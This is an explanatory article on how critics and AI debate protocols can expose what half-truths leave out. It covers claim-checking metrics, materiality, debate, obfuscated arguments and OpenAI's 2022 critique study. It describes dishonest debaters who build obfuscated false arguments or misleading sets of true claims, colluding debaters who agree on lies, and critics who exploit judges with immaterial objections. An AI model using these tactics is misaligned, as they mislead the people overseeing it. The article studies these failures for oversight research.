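# Using critics and debaters to supply what a text leaves out

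## Why checking each sentence misses what a text leaves out

A text can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, by leaving out a fact that would have changed their conclusions. A statement that misleads in this way is a half-truth. Politicians and companies have long produced half-truths on purpose, and language models can produce them by accident when they summarise documents, write up medical consultations or answer long questions. Most automatic fact-checking tests statements one at a time, so it misses facts that the text leaves out. Researchers have therefore tried adding a critic, a model or person assigned to find fault with a text or supply what it leaves out.

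### How claim checking works

Claim checking means splitting a text into separate statements and testing each one against evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual form for long texts, using biographies that language models had written. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 of these facts. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and the early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, in which one model splits the text, a retrieval program fetches passages, and a second model labels each fact true or false.

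Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It checks facts against Google instead of Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its extra steps. SAFE rewrites each fact so that it stands alone ("the film" becomes the film's title), discards facts irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches per fact before rating it. On 786 facts from biographies, the paper found that SAFE matched the majority view of three human annotators 84% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore. SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per text.

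The procedure has since become more efficient, but it still checks only what the text contains. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) first picks out the sentences worth checking and fetches ten search snippets for each. A model then labels each simple sentence as a whole as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For a complicated sentence, the system maps which people, places and things the sentence connects, checks each connection, and searches again only for those it could not settle.

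### What the score cannot register

If a text contains *n* facts and the evidence supports *s* of them, its FActScore is *s*/*n*. When every fact is true, the score is 100%, and deleting one leaves it at (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1), still 100%, however important that fact was. When a text has some errors, deletions do change the score. With 8 supported facts out of 10, cutting a true one lowers the score from 80% to 78%, and cutting a false one raises it to 89%. But because FActScore gives every fact equal weight, cutting a trivial true fact lowers the score as much as cutting the most important one.

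For example, a government takes office with a debt of 100, which rises to 120 in the middle of the term and falls to 102 by the end. A minister announces, "We cut the debt by 15%." The sentence is true, because the drop from 120 to 102 is 15% of 120. But the debt ended the term 2% higher than it began, and most listeners would think it had fallen over the term.

A claim checker finds the figures 120 and 102, marks the minister's sentence as supported and scores it 1 out of 1. If the minister adds that the debt now stands at 102 and that it peaked at 120, the text scores 3 out of 3. If an honest colleague adds a fourth sentence, saying that the debt stood at 100 when the term began, that version scores 4 out of 4, so the misleading text and the honest one both get 100%.

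Better splitting would not help here. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) formalizes the splitting step and requires each smaller claim to follow from the original sentence, with nothing spurious added. "The debt is lower than when we took office" does not follow from the minister's sentence, so a faithful splitter leaves it out, and the verifier never checks the one false belief that the sentence creates. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) reserves the word "misleading" for such cases, where the content is factually correct but its implied meaning is false or unsupported.

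The same limit applies to checkers that use formal logic. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of these checkers, treats it as a real limit because splitting or formalising a claim may preserve its truth but lose what it implies. The survey also reports that such methods can do well on plain arithmetic. VeriFin, a system that ties financial claims to filed data and passes them to a logic solver, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92. But the minister's arithmetic is correct, so checking it would not reveal what the claim leaves out.

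Min and colleagues acknowledged that FActScore measures precision and leaves recall (how much of the relevant information a text covers) to later work. They added that FActScore may not suit writing that deceives on purpose or by implication. One of their examples is a short biography of Mary I of England. It names her parents, mentions her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, and gives the date she became queen. Its precision is high even though it omits how she got back into the line of succession.

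True statements can also mislead in ways other than omission. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced MontageLie, a benchmark of texts whose claims are each correct but together give a distorted account.

The simplest fix is to count facts. SAFE's companion measure calculates recall by dividing the number of supported facts in an answer by a target number *K* and capping the result at 1, then combines recall with precision. This penalises very short answers. For example, *HalluLens* (2025) reports that on the benchmark that goes with SAFE, Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models compared, 92.8, but a combined score of only 73.5 with *K* at 64. But a count doesn't show which facts are missing, so with *K* at three, the minister's three true sentences would get the top score for completeness.

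### Three yardsticks for an omission

To say that a text omits something, a critic needs a standard for what it could have included. Three standards are in common use, and each requires a different kind of access.

A summary can be checked for omissions against the report it summarises, and a clinical note against the record of the consultation. The critic needs both texts. It can then list what the source contains and strike out what the shorter text covers, although a model given both texts may still miss a gap. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, applied this idea to answers drawn from a set of source texts. They argue that nobody can definitively list the facts an answer ought to contain, so they fix the sources in advance, assume that these hold all the key information, and compute the share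 of relevant source facts that the answer covers.

Looking for omissions fact by fact takes a lot of computation. The most detailed method tested compares every statement in the answer with every statement in the sources in both directions, and the source statements with one another. An answer with 20 statements and sources with 100 would need 13,900 comparisons. A single prompt telling a model to list the missing facts did surprisingly well by comparison, though it was somewhat less robust and less detailed.

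A long answer to a question has to be judged against that question, so a critic needs the question and some account of what a complete answer contains. It must either receive that account or build it by research. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, wrote such accounts for 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each required point belongs to one of three tiers, which are weighted 0.6 for critical, 0.3 for valuable and 0.1 for background. Some points allow a choice. For example, an answer about dishes that use an ingredient may need to name only two from a list.

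Their scoring also distinguishes omissions from commission errors, which are false claims a writer introduces by adding or altering something. A missing point earns 0, while a contradicted point subtracts 2 and counts as two checks in the denominator. An answer that meets eight of ten checks in a tier and misses the other two scores 0.8. If it contradicts those two instead, it scores (8 − 4)/(8 + 4), or 0.33. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7% overall.

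Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, built their lists of facts automatically from retrieved documents and had a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it was to the topic. They conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results are more mixed. All six models scored higher on precision for biographies and general writing prompts, but three scored higher on recall for LongFact, a set of factual questions across 38 topics. All six were small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

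A political claim usually has no source document or question to compare it with, so finding what it leaves out requires comparing it with the known evidence on the subject. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a statement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a national e-census. The statement omitted that the government would provide them. A critic of such a claim needs access to outside evidence, through official statistics, news archives or a search engine. It also needs some idea of what the claim is meant to convey, because that determines which omissions are relevant.

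Whether a text leaves anything out can depend on what it is judged against. If the minister's sentence summarises a treasury report that gives the opening debt of 100, it omits that figure. The sentence also lacks the figure needed to answer "Is the debt lower than when you took office?", but it fully answers "How far has the debt fallen from its peak?"

### When an omission matters

Every text omits almost everything. The minister also left out the currency, the interest rate and the names of the creditors, and a critic with the treasury's files could list thousands of other omissions. That list would be accurate but useless to a reader. The critic's job is to show that an omission is material, meaning that the missing information would change what a reasonable reader concludes from the text.

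Securities law has dealt with this problem for decades, because companies must decide what to tell their shareholders. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, reviewed a ruling that had counted as material any fact a reasonable shareholder "might consider important". The Court found that wording too loose and required a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The change from "might" to "would" matters a great deal for critics too, because a critic can argue that almost any missing fact might interest somebody.

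In a later case, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. Macquarie had a subsidiary that stored heavy fuel oil, and its offering documents did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. The share price later fell 41%, and an investor sued. The Court held that the antifraud rule at issue covers silence only if the silence makes something the company said misleading. It defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special significance.

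That last condition limits how far the legal distinction applies to other texts. A clinical note that never mentions a patient's penicillin allergy contains no statement that the missing fact would correct. But doctors expect notes to record allergies, so they would take the omission to mean that the patient has none. Readers have no such expectation of a political claim, so it seems fair to hold the critic to the stricter rule there and ask which statement the missing fact undermines.

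A critic can test whether a missing fact is material by adding it and checking whether the conclusion still holds. A listener who is told that "the debt stood at 100 when the term began" no longer believes that the government reduced the debt over its term. Adding the interest rate doesn't change the listener's conclusion. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) makes the same distinction in its work on detecting half-truths. One of its examples is a claim that unemployment had fallen to a 50-year low, proving that the government's policies worked. The claim left out three relevant facts. Two of them, that most new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count, undermine the claim. The third, strong job growth in hospitality and retail, does not.

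The weak point in all of this is that it depends on the reader's conclusion, which the text does not state. A checker can look up whether the debt fell from 120 to 102, but has to judge what a reasonable listener would take "cut by 15%" to mean, and a listener who already knew the opening figure was not misled. Two careful critics may therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an omission is material.

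### Critics, judges and their errors

A critique is one stated objection, such as "the answer does not mention the opening debt". The judge is the person or model who decides after reading the text and any critiques.

Three rates describe how well a reviewer works. The detection rate, often called recall, is the share of flawed texts (or, in some experiments, of individual flaws) that the reviewer finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts that it flags. A reviewer's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Some studies combine precision and detection rate into a single score, F1, which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, such as true, half-true and false.

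Each of these rates can look reassuring on its own. If a critic has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 200 of 1,000 texts have a material omission, it finds 160 of the flawed texts and wrongly flags 80 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. If only 50 of the texts are flawed, the same critic finds 40 and wrongly flags 95, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. A test set in which half the texts are flawed will therefore make a critic look more useful than it would be on ordinary writing.

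False alarms about omissions are also harder to dismiss than other false alarms. If a critic wrongly calls a statement false, the judge can look up the facts. But a critic that complains of an immaterial omission is usually right that the fact is missing, so the judge has to work out that it does not matter.

In some experiments, a judge watches a debate between two sides arguing opposing positions, and each side has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. If judges reach the right answer more often after debates than after consultancies, the difference measures what the opponent added.

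## The argument that an opponent will disclose what a writer hides

People have long relied on opponents in courtrooms and elections to expose each other's omissions. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists worked out when this works. In 2018, AI researchers proposed a similar contest as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people judging them.

### Disclosure by opposed parties

Suppose the minister who left out the opening debt faces an opposition spokesperson with the same accounts, and a voter takes published figures at face value. Both politicians can withhold figures, but neither can forge them. The debt ended the term at 102. If it began at 100, the debt rose, so the opposition publishes the opening figure to embarrass the minister. If it had begun at 130, the debt would have fallen, and the minister would have published the figure to take credit. Whatever the opening figure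 is, one of them gains by publishing it, so the voter learns it without asking or knowing that anything was missing.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed contests of this kind, in which interested parties try to sway a decision with verifiable information. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, who later extended the model, explained that the parties together disclose everything if, in each possible state of the world, some party wants that state known.

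An opponent is not always necessary. A shrewd voter who knows that the minister has the opening figure can infer from the minister's silence that it is unflattering, since the minister would have mentioned a flattering one. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may add nothing when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and knows what the parties want. When the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic skill if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An opponent can therefore substitute for the reader's own suspicion, which suggests that critics should help credulous readers more than wary ones.

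This reasoning assumes that the parties already hold the facts. Shin, in a 1998 comparison of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, also found that competition between the parties helps a court gather information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why an opponent would search for facts. Suppose a single investigator's pay depends on the final decision. Evidence for a change and evidence against it cancel out, leaving the decision as it would have been with no evidence, so an investigator who has found one kind has little reason to look for the other. Two advocates, each paid when their own side wins, both keep looking. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this work, found that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

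If an opponent will disclose what a writer hides, that is a reason to assign a model to attack a text instead of asking it for a balanced report. But the argument depends on the opponent's incentive to win, so it applies to AI only as far as training rewards a model for winning. A model that is only prompted to criticise is not rewarded for finding the missing fact.

### Debate between two AI systems

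In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed turning this contest into a training method. Two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

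"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply adds a fact that the previous answer left out and that changes the judge's conclusion. The debate stops when one side has nothing to add that would change it again.

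The proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with all the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. The proposal treats the claim as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

They also showed that, under idealised assumptions, a judge with little ability can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob asks for her count in each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. More generally, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can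 solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to pick.

The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The team first trained an image classifier, as the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two players then saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could falsify a pixel, but each could choose pixels that helped its case.

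| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar commits to one digit | Honest player wins, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the judge chose among ten digits on its own but between only two in the main version of the debate, although the liar could try all nine false digits and keep the best. The team also compared debate with random pixels rather than with consultancy, so the results don't isolate the opponent's contribution. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested near-perfect play on a very simple task.

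Most of the liar's successes came from passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let players reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### Five conditions, and a case in which each fails

Taken together, the economic models and the debate proposal require parties with opposed interests, a critic who has the missing fact and enough room to answer, and a judge who can verify the fact and sees why it matters.

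Even bitter rivals may have no reason to disclose a fact. Suppose that both political parties, when in office, moved pension liabilities out of the official debt figure. Voters then hear the parties argue about 100 and 120 but hear nothing about the pensions, because neither side gains by raising them. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studied advisers who can misreport at a cost and may collude. It found only one arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal, which is to consult advisers with opposed interests in public, one after the other. Irving and colleagues likewise reject rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, because nobody has an independent test of honesty and the pair could settle on lies that agree with each other.

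A critic may be fully motivated to disclose a missing fact but not have it. A critic who receives only the clinical note cannot supply the penicillin allergy that it leaves out. The critic's silence can even do harm, because a reader may take it as a sign that nothing is missing. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs debaters of roughly equal strength, and they suggest using the same model on both sides. This evens out ability, but both copies lack any fact that the model never learned.

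Verification fails when the evidence is unavailable. If the treasury never published its opening accounts, a voter who hears 100 from the opposition and 125 from the minister cannot check either figure. Irving and colleagues give a starker case: two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. However, even a small amount of checkable evidence can help a lot. In an informal game about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, each debater could reveal just one pixel. If Alice claimed that a certain pixel was green and Bob chose not to reveal it to prove her wrong, he in effect conceded the point. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems from human feedback, asks whether lying stays harder than telling the truth once the debate moves beyond statements that are easy to check. Later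 experiments tried to meet this condition by letting debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge.

A judge can verify a fact but miss its relevance. A summary of a drug trial might report a large fall in cholesterol and omit that deaths did not fall. A critic can supply the missing result, but a reader who is certain that lower cholesterol saves lives may dismiss it as bad luck in one trial. Irving and colleagues worry about this belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. A true answer can lose a debate if it rests on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues propose majority votes among several judges, training, and identifying the kinds of question that people judge badly. A critic who learns what impresses a judge can also exploit the judge's difficulty in assessing relevance by raising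 true but immaterial omissions.

The holiday debate shows why an opponent needs room to answer. If it ends after Alice's remark about the passport, the judge chooses Alaska, because Bob never gets to mention the expedited service. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still changing at the end, the debate was too short.

The debate format can also prevent an opponent from answering. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. Under their structured rules, a debater had to pick one of the opponent's claims to dispute. Dishonest debaters could then make a set of claims that were each correct but misleading together, which left the honest debater with no false claim to pick. Claim checking has the same problem with half-truths, but here it arose even with an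 opponent present. Barnes and Christiano then added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything said in that round, so the honest debater could dispute the implication directly. An omission critic seems to need the same freedom, since an instruction to "name the false sentence" would prevent it from objecting to an omission when every sentence is true.

### When the opponent knows that something is wrong but not where

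Barnes and Christiano fixed several such faults but could not fix one, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the error, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Prime numbers give a simple example. Quick tests can show that a huge number has factors without finding any of them, but there may be no known practical way to find them. A debater who wants to pass the number off as prime picks a dividing point and claims that there are no factors below it and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The halving strategy from the debate proposal fails here because it relied on Bob always knowing which half contained the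 lie.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can then split each statement in the same way. Each round doubles the number of steps, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and only one is false. A judge who checks one step at random would find the error about 0.1% of the time.

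The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments about the physics problems had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument laid out. A dishonest critic can insist that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and to the judge this looks much like an honest critic objecting to an argument that really is flawed. Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors, so it is uncertain how common the problem is.

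A critic can usually name a missing fact more easily than a flaw in an argument with a thousand steps. Obfuscation therefore seems a smaller threat to a critic of the minister's sentence than to a critic of a long economic forecast. The forecast's conclusion depends on many assumptions, and the critic may know from experience that the result is implausible without being able to say which assumption is wrong.

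### Prover-estimator debate

One reply is to stop requiring the critic to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two sides different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims. The estimator only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge directly. In each round, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it got the direction of the error right, and loses points if it got the direction wrong.

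Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and calls the estimate too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so the average gain is zero. Under the older rules, a flaw that nobody could find let the dishonest side win, but here the prover gains nothing from it on average.

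The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can get a positive expected score against any estimator, however powerful, provided that a suitable argument exists. Second, for any prover strategy, honest or not, some estimator can limit the prover's average score to roughly what its share of correct answers warrants. That estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, as long as each split produces few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 84 million.

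Calling an argument "suitable" involves two assumptions. The first is that the prover can answer every subquestion in the argument correctly. The second is that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion may change with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, so a smaller *ρ* gives a stronger guarantee. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 steps to hold, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn it.

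The protocol rejects true arguments when the prover can find no stable version of them, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They also disclose that the definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in its main theorem, which three of them found and corrected. The result is purely mathematical and shows that a capable estimator exists, but not whether training would produce one or how many real questions have stable arguments.

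The model has a further gap for half-truths, because it assumes a mechanical rule for deciding whether the sub-answers, once settled, establish the larger claim. The minister's subclaims would all pass, as they do in claim checking. The dispute is over whether they support the belief that the debt fell over the term, and the theorem assumes that the rule already gives the right answer.

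## OpenAI's critique model for summaries, 2022

The theory of debate describes ideal opponents, but in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI ran an early direct test of whether a real language model can point out an omission to a reader. Their set-up was simpler than a debate. A model read a passage and a short summary of it, then wrote objections to the summary. A person decided which objections to accept, and the summary's author had no chance to reply. The models are now only of historical interest, but the team's method of checking a critic by planting flaws in advance is still useful.

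### The task and the training data

Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting or a person's family. Paid contractors, known as labellers, wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Most summaries were two to ten sentences long.

One passage describes a quiet king who does everything himself, and its last words identify him as "Minecraft Steve", a video game character. A summary of the setting described a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A claim checker could pass every sentence of that summary, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of the setting.

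Labellers also criticised model-written summaries. Under their instructions, each critique had to make one specific point, and remarks like "This answer could be better" were not allowed. They rated each critique from minor to critical in severity and assigned it a category. "Coverage" was for relevant information that the summary left out, and "accuracy" was for something it got wrong, so these categories roughly match omissions and commission errors.

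For this task, the training set contained 15,277 critiques, 31,279 verdicts on whether a summary had any flaws, and 41,724 verdicts on whether a critique was valid and helpful. The models learned to imitate all three, so the critic gained nothing by exposing flaws in the writer's summary, and the economists' argument about rival parties doesn't apply to it. The critic had the whole passage, so it had access to any fact that the summary left out. The same model also learned to write summaries, so the critic and writer were equally able.

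### Eight critiques and three kinds of summary

The main experiment used passages of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, longer than those used in training. For each question, the model wrote one summary and a labeller wrote two, first an honest one and then a misleading one meant to contain a severe flaw that readers would struggle to spot. Six labellers who had not seen the passage each reviewed one summary, three with the critic's help and three without.

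Labellers with help saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could adopt a critique with one click, edit it, or write their own. Every labeller listed as many flaws as they could and rated the summary from 1 to 7. Those with help found about 50% more flaws, with an increase for all three kinds of summary.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
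|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which labellers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the misleading summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

For every ten flaws that unassisted labellers found, assisted labellers listed about fifteen, ten adopted from the model's critiques and five of their own. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They would probably have found some of the ten flaws without help, so the number adopted overstates what the critic added.

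The critiques added almost no time to labellers' work. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues compared giving labellers no critiques, four critiques or eight. Labellers found 0.74, 1.06 and 1.31 flaws per summary respectively, and took 6.3, 5.8 and 6.3 minutes. They spent about 8.5 minutes per flaw without critiques and 4.8 with eight. In an Alignment Forum post titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team found the control for time unsatisfying because the researchers hadn't fixed how long each group worked.

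Most of the model's critiques were about missing coverage, and coverage critiques also increased the most. By severity, minor points increased the most, though labellers also found more major and critical flaws. For example, in one of the paper's random samples, a summary of Noël Oakeshott's family said that she and her husband had four children. Four of the model's eight critiques were requests for the children's names in slightly different words, and a fifth supplied the names. A labeller marked all five as helpful.

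The names are certainly missing, but they probably wouldn't change what a reader concludes about the family. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* shows the same difficulty in a summary of a cricket tournament. The model's critique was that the summary should name the winner, and a revised version did so. The post's author considered this critique typical and could see how it helped, but was unsure how much extra length such details justify. If every critique calls for one more fact, the summary will grow until it is as long as the passage.

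### Checking critiques against planted flaws

Finding more flaws is an improvement only if the flaws are real, and Saunders and colleagues noted that false ones could confound the result. Labellers who see eight objections may accept some bad ones, and the counts don't distinguish a misleading critique of a good summary from a valid critique of a poor one. For example, one labeller accepted an objection to an honest summary even though the model had rated the objection's helpfulness at only 0.09 out of 1. Without an independent list of that summary's flaws, nobody can tell whether the labeller was right to accept it.

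The misleading summaries provide such a list. The labeller who wrote each one also wrote a critique exposing its flaw, and later checked whether other labellers had found it. One summary listed preventing offences by judges among the duties of Azerbaijan's interior ministry, which the passage did not support. A labeller working without model critiques complained that the summary left out other duties, but missed the planted error. A labeller who was shown model critiques adopted one that identified it.

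Across all the misleading summaries, the detection rate for planted flaws rose from 27% to 45% with help. Each figure has an error margin of 5 points (one standard deviation), so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own margin of error and is unlikely to be chance. The same authors also judged whether the other critiques were valid. Precision was similar, at 71% with help and 73% without, but labellers with help wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The number of critiques that were both valid and new rose only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.24, which is within the margin of error.

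Planting flaws is a good test because the flaws are known before the critic starts. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* calls it the paper's cleanest evaluation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, observe that most studies of this kind check only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real problem. A judge who rejects one bad answer for the wrong reason may accept the next bad answer. Their collection therefore pairs long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban with expert notes on what is wrong with each.

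Even with the critic's help, labellers found only 45% of the planted flaws. That figure combines false statements with omissions, so it is not a detection rate for omissions alone. The paper's examples include a summary that says soldiers took a girl's mother when they actually took her father, and a blank answer to a question that the passage does answer. The planted flaws may also be easier to explain than the gaps models leave by accident, because a person designed each one and could describe it in a sentence.

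The experiment gives no false-alarm rate, because the critic had to object to every summary, even a perfect one, and the team had no set of summaries known to be sound. Ratings may have fallen from 5.6 to 4.9 because labellers judged the summaries more accurately, or because eight objections make any text look worse.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried a test closer to what a judge needs. Labellers picked the better of two summaries, and the team compared their choices with the combined verdict of five people. Critiques written by humans improved the choices by a statistically significant amount. The model's critiques improved them only slightly, within the noise, and the team dropped the test because it needed far more labelling. So there is fairly good evidence that the model's critiques helped people find more flaws, but only weak evidence that they helped people judge better.

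The task was also easy. A person needs about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, according to *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's own account of the work. A critic might help more when the reader can't check the source so quickly, but that reader would also be less able to reject a bad critique.

### Telling that an answer is flawed and saying how

Saunders and colleagues wanted to measure the gap between a model's ability to tell that an answer is flawed (discrimination) and its ability to say how (critique). A model with this gap may rate a summary as flawed and then write a critique that misses the flaw, much as a teacher can often tell that an essay is weak before being able to say why.

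The OpenAI team compared discrimination and critique by using each to choose between two answers from the same model. For discrimination, they kept the answer the model rated as less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model wrote one objection to each answer, a person judged how valid and severe the objections were, and the team kept the answer with the less serious objection. They then compared the quality of the answers each method kept. Counting ties as half a win, an answer chosen at random would beat a random one of the pair 50% of the time, and always choosing the better answer would raise that to 75%.

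On summaries, selecting answers by discrimination gave better results than selecting them by critique, and the gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. Showing the person eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but apparently did not close it. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but their ability to tell that something was wrong improved about as quickly.

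In a related test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Its direct verdict on whether a summary had flaws worked better than the helpfulness score of its best critique, no matter how many critiques it wrote. The team concluded that a simple two-step debate, with one answer and one critique, would probably not train models as well as direct human judgements on this task.

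OpenAI interpreted the gap between discrimination and critique as a sign that models "know about" problems that they cannot or do not put into words. If so, a model might detect a missing fact that its critique never mentions. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge a less interesting explanation. The model may have recognised a labeller's writing style and learned that this labeller's summaries tend to have flaws, without detecting any particular flaw. The gap also varied by task. Critique did better than discrimination on adding large numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions, probably because a program with the right answers was screening the critiques.

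Later work has tried to close the gap through training. *Critique-RL* (2025) rewards a critic first for detecting errors and then for making suggestions that help another model fix them. In one of its examples, a critic trained only by imitation misses an error. After the first stage it detects the error, and after the second it also makes a suggestion that leads to the correct answer. An earlier benchmark hid the gap because, as *RealCritic* (2025) points out, it graded a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct, even if the critique itself was poor.

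Newer models show a different failure. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives models pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which makes one version solvable and the other impossible. Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that would expose the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion on 14 of 30 impossible versions. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it got wrong, and in five of those it still gave numbers for a physical state that can't exist. In these eight cases, the critique is in the text but the final answer doesn't reflect it, so a judge who reads only the final answer would miss the flaw. Because each impossible problem has a solvable version, the design can also measure false alarms, which the 2022 experiment could not.

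### Later tests on long answers

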